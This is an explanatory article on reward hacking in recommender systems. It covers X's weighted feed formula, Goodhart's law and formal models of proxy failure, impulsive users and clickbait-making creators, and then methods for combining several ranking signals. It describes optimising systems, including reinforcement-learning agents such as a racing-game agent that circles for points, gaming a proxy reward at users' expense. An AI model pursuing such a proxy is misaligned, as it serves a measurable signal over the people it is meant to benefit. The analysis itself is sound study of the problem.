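# Reward hacking in ranking and recommender systems: single metrics, multi-signal objectives and user satisfaction

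## How ranking systems score items, and what counts as reward hacking

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a person sees from a catalogue too large to browse. Shops use such systems for products, booking sites for hotels, and social networks for posts and videos. Most of them rank items by predicted behaviour, such as how likely the person is to click, buy, reply or keep watching. Designers usually want something harder to observe, often user satisfaction, meaning how good people judge an item or a session to have been on reflection. Reward hacking is when a system raises an easily observed measure in a way that lowers, or fails to raise, the outcome its designers wanted.

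Ranking systems came to rely on behaviour partly because people would not keep rating items. GroupLens, a mid-1990s system for sorting posts on the Usenet discussion forum, asked readers to rate posts with a single keystroke, and Netflix began with star ratings. Designers then turned to clicks and purchases, which users produce anyway, according to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a September 2020 workshop of 40 researchers, platform managers, journalists and others. This gave platforms far more data, but they had to infer users' opinions from it.

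### One request, from catalogue to screen

The social network X, formerly Twitter, publishes much of the code behind its For You feed, so a request to that feed is a convenient example. X (2026) describes the steps in its code documentation (version of 15 May 2026).

When a user opens the app, the software loads their recent likes, replies and other actions, along with the list of accounts they follow. It then retrieves candidate posts. One source supplies recent posts from followed accounts. Another searches posts from the whole network. One model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, a second does the same for every post, and the posts whose numbers most closely match the user's become candidates. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted walk-through of X's August 2026 code, puts the resulting pool at a few thousand posts. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts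 the user has already seen, posts from blocked accounts and posts containing muted words.

For each post that remains, a neural network estimates the probability that this particular user will take each of a set of actions. The May documentation lists 15 of them, including liking, replying, reposting, following the author, pausing on the post, pressing "not interested", and reporting it. (The August code has about sixty predictions, by the blogger's count.) A weighted sum turns these estimates into the ranking score:

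score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The network learns the probabilities from past behaviour, whereas X's staff set the weights. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* gives some of the weights for August 2026: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, −43 for "not interested" and −234 for a report. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of replying to it and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. Counting only these three actions, the post scores 0.050 + 0.050 − 0.023, or about 0.077. A more quarrelsome post, with chances of 4%, 3% and 0.02%, scores 0.020 + 0.150 − 0.047, or about 0.123. The quarrelsome post ranks higher, although the user is less than half as likely to like it and twice as likely to report it.

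*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply one viewer's predicted probabilities, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received. One report therefore doesn't cancel 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), as the large negative weights might suggest. Reports are so rare that they need a very large weight to affect the score at all.

After computing the sum, the system adjusts each post's score. In the August code, an author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5% of its score and the third keeps 43.75%. Later posts keep less, but never below 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%. The system then sorts the posts by adjusted score and selects 50. A final check removes spam, deleted posts and violent material, and the user sees 35 posts.

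A score determines where an item ranks, but not how many people see it. In 2023, when Twitter first published its code, the formula multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warned that this did not mean two to four times the audience. Reach depends on how users respond to what they see and how the system then responds to them, and only the company could have measured that. He also wrote that most major platforms share a well-known template for ranking by engagement, which is some reason to think X's pipeline is typical of feeds. Online shops publish much less about their ranking systems.

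### What it means to say that a platform "maximises" something

Critics often say that a platform maximises clicks, time or outrage. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four things this can mean. The paper came out of a day-long workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms, and combines public evidence with what the participants recalled from their work. The last column of the table below adds examples from an invented shop.

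| Level | What the company does with the metric | Typical metrics on a feed | Invented shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Sets it as a target for a team or the whole firm | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking posts | Yearly revenue after refunds |
| Team goal against a holdout | Compares users over 6–12 months with a random group that did not get the new features | Change in daily active users, views or quality | Change in the number of returning customers |
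| Launch criterion | Decides after an A/B test of one or two weeks whether to release a feature | Change in clicks, views or quality | Change in conversion, the share of views that end in a purchase |
| Term in the ranking score | Multiplies it by a weight for every item and every user | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality | Predicted probability of a purchase |

In October 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, described a new ranking model that predicts more accurately how long a user will view a post, which is part of the post's ranking score. In the same announcement he claimed record highs in "user active seconds", a total for the whole platform. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* points out that nobody outside the company has verified that figure. The statement "X maximises time" could refer to the ranking score or the platform total, and it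 could be true of one and false of the other, so each needs its own evidence.

The levels are also only loosely connected. Companies would like ranking weights that bring users back over the long run, but Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no consensus on how to estimate them. Experiments would have to be large, long and numerous, and past data mix the effect of the weights with differences between users. So predicted clicks can differ from the clicks in a two-week test, those clicks can be a poor guide to retention (whether users keep coming back) over a year, and retention can differ from satisfaction because people stay on services they complain about.

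### Proxies, Goodhart's law and reward hacking

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that a company optimises in place of what it wants. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes proxies as easier to measure or optimise than the real goal, and gives the example of a recommender meant to serve its users' subjective well-being. Such a system can log clicks but not the well-being that follows them, so its designers use a proxy.

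The problem with proxies is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In 1975 he observed, about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once authorities use them for control. The popular version of the law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." On a news site, for example, while editors choose the front page, the stories readers click are probably, on the whole, the ones that interest them. Once software orders the page by clicks, headlines that attract clicks for any other reason also rise and crowd the top. Partnership on AI places clickbait in this gap between what users value and what they click.

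"Reward hacking" comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) defines it as an agent exploiting flaws or unintended shortcuts in its reward function to score highly in ways that depart from the designer's goals. A standard example is an agent in a racing game that circles to collect points and never finishes the race. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) formally defines a proxy reward as hackable if it can rise while the true reward falls.

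Most ranking systems do not learn in this way, so the term "reward hacking" applies to them more loosely. Their models are trained by supervised learning to make predictions that match logged behaviour. Training rewards them for predicting clicks correctly, not for causing them, and people choose the weights. The way the company uses these models justifies borrowing the term. It sorts by predicted clicks, collects new clicks from the sorted feed, retrains the models on them, and keeps whichever changes raise clicks in A/B tests. Repeated over years, this process pushes the metric upward much as a learning agent would.

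The looser use is common in the research literature. *Recommendation with Generative Models* (Deldjoo, He and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to conventional recommenders that exploit biases in their reward function to raise engagement. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) cites recommender systems as a real case in which hand-designed rewards harmed users' experience, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists feeds that promote emotionally extreme posts alongside the racing game. This use of the term doesn't imply that a click model wants clicks or that the engineers who train it like clickbait.

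### Two products

Suppose a shop has two products to show. Product A sells to 6% of the people who view it, and 30% of its buyers send it back. Product B sells to 5% of viewers, and 5% of buyers return it. For every 10,000 views of each:

| | Sales | Returns | Kept sales | Kept sales minus returns, per view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 600 | 180 | 420 | 0.024 |
| Product B | 500 | 25 | 475 | 0.045 |

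A shop that ranks items by conversion rate puts item A (0.06) above item B (0.05), even though buyers return A more often. If a kept sale counts as +1 and a return as −1, A scores 0.024 per view and B scores 0.045, so B should rank first.

Product B would still rank above A with many values other than −1. If a returned sale is worth *r* and a kept one is worth 1, A scores 0.042 + 0.018*r* per view and B scores 0.0475 + 0.0025*r*, so A scores higher only when *r* exceeds about 0.35. Ranking by conversion implicitly sets *r* at 1, which treats a returned sale as worth the same as a kept one. Few shopkeepers would defend that assumption if they saw it stated.

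Every prediction in this example is accurate. The fault is in the target, so a better model of purchases would rank A first with more confidence. A short A/B test can also miss the problem. Customers may take weeks to return things, so a test of one or two weeks can show the gain in sales but end before most of the returns arrive. Sales minus returns is still a proxy for satisfaction. Some people keep a disappointing kettle because posting it back is a nuisance, while others return a shirt they liked because it was the wrong size.

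### Three routes to exploitation

Product A rose without anybody trying to cheat. It scored well with the trained model for the wrong reason, and there is a fair amount of evidence that this happens on feeds. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 internal Facebook analysis in which posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to be classed as low quality by the company's own scoring system. They also quote Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content the closer it gets to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. Many workshop participants had seen the same pattern on their own platforms, especially in political and health content.

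The size of the effect is hard for outsiders to measure. When a feed combines engagement predictions with quality scores, a less engaging post needs a higher quality score to be shown. Engagement and quality can therefore look negatively correlated among the posts users see, even if they are unrelated across all posts. Two studies in the same review also suggest the opposite effect. In one, switching users to a chronological feed in 2020 raised the share of views that went to untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. But the engagement-ranked feeds in both studies already used quality scores, so the studies cannot isolate the effect of engagement ranking.

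Reward hacking can also come from sellers and creators, who can see what the ranking favours and supply more of it. The seller of product B might copy the flattering photographs on A's page, which would raise both conversion and returns. Cunningham and colleagues recount that Facebook found in 2019 that administrators outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for African American, Christian and Native American audiences. Their main tactic was to copy and repost material that had already drawn high engagement. Improving the click model would not have stopped them, because the posts did attract the engagement it predicted.

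Platforms therefore have a reason to keep parts of the score secret and to keep changing it. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X left the systems that predict rule violations out of its August 2026 code release so that spammers could not use them as a guide. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who read successive releases of the code, describes labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to the code's description, a post with the reply label gets no credit for predicted replies, though Mick could not confirm that this rule was active.

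Users act strategically too. Narayanan noted that "not interested" carried a heavy weight in Twitter's 2023 formula and advised readers to spend a little time teaching the feed what they did not want. Doing so may well improve the user's own feed, so it need not be reward hacking. But the logged action is then no longer a spontaneous reaction to a post, although the model treats it as one. A more harmful version would be a group agreeing to report an opponent's posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that X's published formula would not deduct a fixed amount for each report, but such a campaign could still affect the training data or the separate moderation systems. Cunningham and colleagues warn in general terms that people can game both engagement and user controls, and that a small fraction of users accounts for most of the engagement on many platforms. They do not estimate how often users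 game these signals deliberately, and there is much less evidence about this than about clickbait or copied posts.

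## Theory of single-metric failure

Ranking by conversion can put the wrong product first. A platform with millions of items can't check for such errors one by one, so it needs to know in general when pushing a metric higher will hurt its users. Several mathematical models address this question, each based on a different cause of failure: measurement error, things the metric leaves out, users' own impulses, or what creators do to get shown.

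### Selecting on a noisy measure

Suppose each item has a true value to the user, and these values follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1. The platform sees only a proxy score, which equals the value plus an independent error, also normal with mean zero, and with variance *s*. An item with proxy score *p* then has

expected value = *p* / (1 + *s*)

This is the ordinary regression line of value on score. The covariance between the two is 1 and the variance of the score is 1 + *s*. If error varies as much as value does, *s* is 1, and an item that scores 4 is worth 2 on average. High scores come partly from value and partly from error, so the ranking selects for both.

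A team that reads the score as the value will overestimate the value, and the overestimate grows with the score. Expected value still rises with the score, so choosing items by score benefits users and isn't reward hacking. Suppose *s* is 1 and the platform shows the top scorer from a pool of candidates. From a pool of 10, the winner scores 2.2 and is worth 1.1 on average, compared with zero for a random pick. From a pool of 1,000, it scores 4.6 and is worth 2.3 on average. Reducing the error, for example by averaging several signals, would improve the results, but even a very noisy measure is better than none.

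Harm requires a further condition. One possibility is that whatever inflates the score also tends to go with low value. Let *c* be the covariance between value and error. The expected value at score *p* becomes *p*(1 + *c*) / (1 + *s* + 2*c*), which is negative for positive scores once *c* falls below −1. This requires the error to vary more than value does and to have a strong negative correlation with it. For example, if *s* is 4 and the correlation is −0.6, then *c* is −1.2 and an item that scores 4 has an expected value of about −0.3. Items with higher scores are then worse on average, and a random pick would serve the user better. Exaggerated headlines fit this description if exaggeration affects clicks more than merit does and weak stories are exaggerated the most.

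The other candidate is heavy-tailed error, where extreme errors are far more common than a normal distribution allows. Suppose 99 items in 100 have an error variance of 1 and the hundredth has an error variance of 100, perhaps because bots clicked on it. Expected value is then about 1.5 at a score of 3, 1.9 at 4, 1.5 at 5 and 0.3 at 6. About nine in ten items that score 6 are high-variance items. If the tail is heavy enough, as with a power law, expected value falls back to the average as the score rises. Strict selection then does worse than mild selection, but no worse in the limit than a random pick. Users end up below that level only if error tends to be higher where value is lower.

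### What a safe proxy requires

Joar Skalse and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for proxies that cannot go wrong however hard a system optimises them. Their definition concerns policies, meaning rules for what to do in each situation; on a platform, a policy decides which items to show to whom. Each reward function gives every policy an expected total, *J*. A proxy and a true reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

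*J*proxy(π) < *J*proxy(π′) and *J*true(π) > *J*true(π′)

In the invented shop, "show B first" and "show A first" are such a pair.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and is worth 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, no set of rooms can score higher than another set that is worth more, because the kitchen, which the proxy ignores, is worth no more than either room it counts.

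That safety disappears once the robot may act at random. A policy that cleans only the attic gets 1 from the proxy and has a true value of 1. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine days in ten gets only 0.9 from the proxy, but its true value is 1.9. The main theorem generalises this by showing that, over the set of all policies, including randomised ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy in the same order as the true reward or give every policy the same score. Limiting the set to policies that come close to the best achievable score doesn't help.

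For a finite set of policies, by contrast, there is always a safe proxy that is neither trivial nor a copy of the true ranking. This result covers a deterministic system that sorts a finite catalogue for a finite number of users. But the theorem guarantees only that such a proxy exists, so clicks may still not be a safe proxy.

The definition is also very strict, because a single reversed pair makes a proxy hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely the system is to find it. Skalse and colleagues accept this criticism and note that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked.

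### Attributes that the metric leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which optimising a proxy is certain to cause harm. In its model, the world has several attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, increasing one attribute means reducing another. Designers write a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and an optimiser raises it step by step until it can go no higher.

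Their own example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall utility is the sum of the four attributes. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy because the other two are harder to measure. The table shows one possible path, assuming that no attribute can fall below zero and that the feed starts out diverse and healthy.

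| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Overall utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Utility at its highest | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its highest | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising for revenue and engagement helps at first, because the feed started with too little of both. The optimiser then keeps sacrificing other attributes to increase them, even after the losses outweigh the gains. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that overall utility rose and then fell whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

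They prove that if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because the optimiser could otherwise reduce it further and use the freed resources to increase something the proxy counts. This minimum need not be disastrous. The loss can grow without limit only if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and every sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns typically satisfy the second condition, because people care less about each further unit of, say, revenue, or each unit requires giving up more of everything else.

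Limited attention is a plausible source of the trade-off in a real feed, since a slot that holds one post can't hold another. The assumption of endless optimisation towards a fixed goal is weaker, because companies revise their metrics. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that utility rises if the optimiser takes small steps without wasting resources and people keep updating the proxy to include the attributes that currently matter most. Holding the omitted attributes constant also works, since any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. Both remedies require someone to track the omitted attributes, but designers often omit attributes because they are hard to track.

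### Users who keep watching after they want to stop

In the models above, the user makes no decisions. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) places the conflict within the user. The platform in its model tries to make users happy and treats long sessions as a sign that they are. The paper compares the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has finished the potato chips and refills the bowl, when the guest was hoping the host would take it away.

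The user consists of two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to the item on the screen. System 2 is reflective and looks ahead, and its preferences count as what the user really wants.

1. System 2 decides whether to open the app. It weighs the whole expected session, including the part it won't control.
2. Each item that still interests system 2 gives it an average value *v*. Each item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could have done with the time.
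3. After each item, system 2's interest continues with probability *q*. It therefore lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. Kleinberg and colleagues call *q* the span of the content.
4. When the interest has gone, system 2 would like to leave. But each item has a probability *m* of hooking system 1, and then the user goes straight on to the next one. This adds *m*/(1 − *m*) items on average, each of which costs *W* and brings nothing. The term for *m* is moreishness.

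Adding up the wanted and unwanted items gives

session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *m*/(1 − *m*)

utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *mW*/(1 − *m*)

Moreishness lengthens the session and lowers the user's utility. If the utility would be negative, the user stays away. The table shows the results of the formulas for *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

| Content | *q* | *m* | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
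| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| The most moreish the user will accept | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The last two rows have the same session length, so a platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart. If it keeps increasing moreishness, session length climbs steadily from 5 to 10 and then drops to zero because the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when moreishness is the only thing a platform can vary, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility.

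Gripping content may also be more enjoyable. Suppose *v* rises by 0.8 for every unit of *m*. As *m* goes from 0 to 0.5, utility increases from 5 to 6 and sessions get longer, so engagement is a good guide to utility over this range. Beyond it, utility falls while sessions keep growing, reaching about 13.6 items when utility is zero.

More generally, if the most engaging content is not the content that serves users best, it must either be more moreish or hold real interest for longer while giving less value per item. The second case doesn't involve impulsiveness, as when a long series of instructional videos keeps a sensible person watching though one short video would have been enough. Conversely, if nothing on the platform is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility. For example, if *m* is never above 0.05, values are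 within 0.05 of 2, and the best session is five items long, maximising engagement loses at most about 0.6 out of a utility of about 5.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest ways to find out which situation a platform is in. If sessions lengthen while fewer people open the app, moreishness is a likely cause. The platform could also insert a break into the feed, because people who are still interested will carry on and people who are merely hooked will tend to leave. Surveys after sessions could help too, since in the model satisfaction eventually falls with session length when *m* is larger than *q*, and eventually rises when *q* is larger.

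The model shows what can happen but does not estimate how often it does. It also leaves out habit formation and assumes that users correctly foresee how much a typical session is worth to them. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) makes the stronger claim that behavioural data, especially in high volumes, disproportionately reflect fast emotional reactions. If so, moreishness would affect much of the data that ranking models learn from.

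*Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) models a similar conflict in how users choose between items. Users weigh an item's enrichment, or lasting benefit, against how tempting it is. They may therefore choose a tempting but mediocre item over a better one, or over a better activity off the platform. The best recommender in this model considers both how enriching an item would be and how likely the user is to choose it, so it doesn't just recommend enriching items that users won't open.

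In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) extends the two-system model to examine whether users could fix the problem themselves by refusing what they don't want. System 2 decides whether to engage with an item, and system 1 decides for how long. Suppose someone wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. If the singer keeps them listening for ten tracks and calm music for five, an engagement-maximising system will recommend the singer unless they turn the singer down more than half the time. Each refusal means giving up some immediate enjoyment. Shirali shows that steering the system is worthwhile only for users who plan far enough ahead, and that the system steers everyone else towards its own objective.

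A signal that takes a little effort to send, such as an extra click on a button with no other benefit, greatly reduces how far ahead users need to plan. "Not interested" buttons resemble such a signal. But Shirali assumes that the algorithm already knows how users of each type behave and responds optimally, so the result is an upper bound on how well a real button would work.

### Creators who respond to the ranking

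So far the catalogue has stayed fixed. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, let creators decide what to make. Two or more creators compete to be shown to a user. Each chooses how much to invest in quality and how much to use gaming tricks such as clickbait. In their simplest version,

engagement = quality + gaming

user's utility = quality − gaming/*t* + *α*

creator's cost = quality + *γ* × gaming

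Here *t* is the user's tolerance for tricks, *α* is the value of an item made with no effort, and *γ*, between 0 and 1, is the cost of gaming relative to quality. A creator earns 1 if the platform shows their item. The platform shows the most engaging item among those the user would accept, and the user accepts any item that is at least as good as leaving.

Gaming raises engagement with less effort than quality does, so creators add only as much quality as they need to keep the user from leaving. With *t* and *α* both at 1, an item with a gaming level of 1.5 needs a quality of 0.5, which brings the user's utility to exactly zero. An item with more gaming needs more quality. In equilibrium, where no creator can gain by changing strategy alone, creators randomise over such combinations, so the highest-quality items also contain the most clickbait.

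Immorlica and colleagues then compare the user's welfare with a deliberately low baseline, a platform that picks at random among acceptable items. Random picks give creators no reason to invest in quality or use tricks. If *α* is positive, creators make effortless items and the user gets *α* from each. Under engagement ranking, when tricks take no effort, competition drives the user's utility to zero. When all users are alike, engagement ranking is always worse for them than random picks if *α* is positive, and both leave them with nothing if *α* is zero or negative. With two types of user, either system can be better.

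Ranking by engagement can produce less total engagement than ranking by quality. This can happen when users differ widely in their tolerance, because under engagement ranking each creator then aims at one small group, expects a small audience and invests little. It doesn't happen when users are all alike, and ranking by quality is possible only if the platform can observe quality.

When all users in the model are identical, making tricks harder lowers the quality of what they consume, because creators still use the tricks and have less effort left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that publishing the ranking metric could help, since creators would waste less effort working it out. X, by contrast, withheld part of its code to keep it from spammers. The two positions differ partly because the model assumes that users recognise a bad item beforehand and refuse it, whereas spam works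 by fooling people.

The empirical support is thin. Immorlica and colleagues used a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users rated posts from their own feeds, treating the author's anger as a measure of gaming and likes as a measure of quality. The two correlated positively but weakly, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. The correlation was not significant for non-political posts in the chronological feed. Likes are a poor measure of quality because they are also a form of engagement. If anger attracts likes, the same correlation would appear even if angry authors invested no more in quality.

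### The revealed-preference reply

Revealed preference is the assumption that people choose what they value. On this basis, an economist might object that an item was worth it to users who click, buy and keep scrolling, and that an outsider who calls it junk is substituting their own taste. The assumption has a respectable record and holds in each of the models under some conditions.

| Model | When following people's choices serves them well |
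|---|---|
| Noisy selection | Errors are independent of value and extreme errors are rare |
| Hackable proxies | Choices rank the available policies without ever reversing the true order |
| Omitted attributes | Choices reflect everything people care about, or the rest stays fixed |
| Impulsive and reflective systems | Little content is moreish, and items have similar value |
| Competing creators | Creators can raise engagement only by raising quality |

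The reply is strongest for the decision to use a service at all. In the models of Kleinberg and colleagues and of Immorlica and colleagues, people never do worse on average than they would by staying away, because they foresee the downsides and can leave. A loyal user is therefore some evidence that a feed is better than no feed. But the same user would also be loyal to a better feed, so loyalty can't show that the ranking is good. In the creator model, every user chooses rationally rather than on impulse, and competition for engagement can still leave them with no benefit.

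Individual choices are also poor evidence of effects on other people. Someone may enjoy sharing a misleading post even though it lowers community well-being, one of the attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example. The models also assume that tastes are fixed, but a system trained on long-run engagement might increase engagement by changing what people want.

Some evidence supports the economist's view. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which Donnelly and colleagues estimated that personalised rankings gave consumers substantially more surplus than a uniform list of bestsellers, though the gains were unevenly distributed. Consumer surplus is the difference between what a purchase is worth to buyers and what they pay. Economists usually infer that worth from people's choices. An estimate made this way can show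 that personalisation helps people find what they choose, but it can't detect purchases they regret.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective system's wishes are the person's real ones. A defender of revealed preference could say that the impulsive system's wishes are just as real. That position is harder to maintain because some people choose to add break reminders to their feeds. Setting a reminder and scrolling past it are both choices, and revealed preference alone gives no reason to follow one rather than the other.

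## Combining several signals: methods and limits

Few large platforms rank by one measure. Cunningham and colleagues report that a feed's full ranking formula often adds hundreds of terms and adjustments to its core engagement predictions. Extra signals can average out errors and cover things users care about that a single metric leaves out.

A signal added to the score may not serve the user, though. *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (Jannach, 2022) gives the example of a hotel booking site that wants to recommend hotels that suit the guest, but also to earn more commission by favouring slightly more expensive ones and to give every property enough exposure to keep its owner on the site.

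### Weighted sums and products

X's weighted sum of predicted probabilities is an example of what Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, call the most common approach in practice. The invented shop can use a weighted sum too, with a weight of 1 on a purchase and −*w* on a purchase that comes back:

score = p(buy) × (1 − *w* × p(return))

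Here p(return) is the share of buyers who return the product. Product A scores 0.06 × (1 − 0.3*w*) and product B scores 0.05 × (1 − 0.05*w*). At *w* = 0 the shop again ranks by conversion alone, and A comes first. B overtakes A once *w* exceeds about 0.65. Setting *w* to 2 counts a kept sale as +1 and a return as −1, which gives the earlier scores of 0.024 for A and 0.045 for B.

A weighted sum lets a high prediction on one signal make up for a very low one on another. Suppose three videos have scores out of 10 for engagement and for survey rating: 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4. The balanced video is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative beats it on one measure without losing on the other. Yet no pair of positive weights puts it first, because if the weights add up to 1, it scores 4 and the better of the other two scores at least 5. Jeunen and colleagues point out that a weighted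 sum can reach every Pareto-optimal outcome when the set of best trade-offs is convex, which roughly means that it has no dents. The set in this example is not convex because the balanced video lies in a dent between the other two.

Multiplying the predictions avoids this particular problem. If *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on are the predictions, and *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on are their weights, then

score = *f*₁^*a*₁ × *f*₂^*a*₂ × …

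With both weights at 1, the balanced video scores 16 and the others score zero. Multiplying signals penalises an item that does badly on any one of them, which is useful if a bad survey rating should count against a video however many people click on it. Multiplying also makes the ranking sensitive to errors in small probabilities, since halving a prediction of 0.002 has the same effect on the score as halving one of 0.2 with the same weight.

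### Combining objectives during training

A platform can also combine its objectives earlier, while it trains the model. Training reduces a loss, which is a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. With several objectives, engineers minimise a weighted total:

*L* = Σ λₖ × *L*ₖ

What the weights do depends on what the model outputs. Suppose it outputs a single score *s* for each item, and engineers train that score to match both clicks *c* and survey answers *v*, using squared errors. The total loss is λ₁(*s* − *c*)² + λ₂(*s* − *v*)², and the score that minimises it on average is

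*s* = (λ₁ × expected *c* + λ₂ × expected *v*) / (λ₁ + λ₂)

The model learns a weighted average of the two, which gives much the same result as a weighted sum of separate predictions. Missing data can change how much each signal counts. If only one view in 1,000 has a survey answer, λ₂ must be 1,000 times as large as λ₁ for surveys and clicks to count equally. Airbnb's distillation method also trains one model on several objectives.

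If the model instead has a separate output for each behaviour, the loss weights determine which predictions it gets right when it can't get them all right. Doubling the weight on the survey loss may make the survey predictions more accurate, but a ranking formula still has to move well-rated items up the list. With separate outputs, staff can change that formula immediately, whereas changing the loss means retraining the model.

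### Limits instead of weights

The third method is to maximise one primary objective and set limits on the others. If *J*₀ is the primary objective of a ranking policy π, and *J*₁ must not fall below a level *c*, the problem is

maximise *J*₀(π) subject to *J*₁(π) ≥ *c*

The usual way to solve it is to turn the limit into a price. The Lagrangian, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, is

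*J*₀(π) + λ × (*J*₁(π) − *c*), with λ ≥ 0

For any fixed λ, maximising this expression is the same as maximising the weighted sum *J*₀ + λ*J*₁. The system ranks with some starting value of λ and measures *J*₁. It raises λ if *J*₁ is below the limit, lowers λ if *J*₁ is above the limit, and repeats.

Suppose the shop wants as many sales as possible from 10,000 views but will accept no more than 100 returns. Showing only A would bring 600 sales and 180 returns, and showing only B would bring 500 sales and 25 returns. The best choice is to give A about 48% of the views, which brings about 548 sales and 100 returns. Each view moved from B to A adds 0.01 sales and 0.0155 returns, so allowing one more return would add 0.01/0.0155, or about 0.65, of a sale. This is also the weight on returns at which A and B tie in the weighted sum. Any other fixed weight would give all the views to one product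 instead of this mixture.

A manager may find it easier to set an acceptable limit on returns than to say how many sales a return is worth. The weight given to each return also adjusts automatically if returns rise, for example after Christmas. But reducing returns below the limit does not improve the score, so a policy with 100 returns and 548 sales ranks above one with 50 returns and 547 sales. Limits therefore suit obligations better than they suit goals. Jannach mentions job sites that have to give each paid advertisement a minimum number of relevant views.

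He writes that re-ranking is probably the most common technique in the research literature. The system first sorts items by predicted relevance, then reorders the list to improve something else, usually a single property such as diversity.

### YouTube's 2019 multi-task network

All of these methods require predictions of several behaviours, and running a separate large model for each one would take too much computation on a large platform. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong et al., 2019) describes how YouTube predicted them together. For each of a few hundred candidate videos to follow the one a user was watching, the system predicted several behaviours and combined the predictions into one score.

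The team sorted the behaviours into two groups. "Engagement" covered clicks and time spent watching, and "satisfaction" covered likes, dismissals and ratings. These labels can be misleading, because people can like clickbait. The system was trained to predict yes-or-no behaviours, such as likes, with a cross-entropy loss, which heavily penalises confident wrong predictions. For quantities such as time spent and ratings, it used a squared loss.

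An ordinary multi-task network passes all its inputs through the same lower layers and then splits into one branch per behaviour. This saves computing, but it can harm the predictions when the behaviours have little to do with each other, since the features that predict a click may not predict a good rating. YouTube used a design called Multi-gate Mixture-of-Experts instead:

1. A shared layer turns the information about the user, the current video and the candidate into a list of numbers, *x*.
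2. Several small networks, called experts, each process *x*. Expert *i* produces *f*ᵢ(*x*).
3. For each behaviour *k*, a gate computes a set of shares *g*ᵢᵏ(*x*) that add up to 1.
4. The network mixes the experts in those shares, Σ *g*ᵢᵏ(*x*) × *f*ᵢ(*x*), and a final branch turns the mixture into a prediction for behaviour *k*.

Click predictions might therefore draw mainly on one pair of experts and rating predictions on another. In the trained network, some engagement predictions shared experts, while the satisfaction predictions tended to rely on a small set of their own. This is some evidence that the two groups carried different information.

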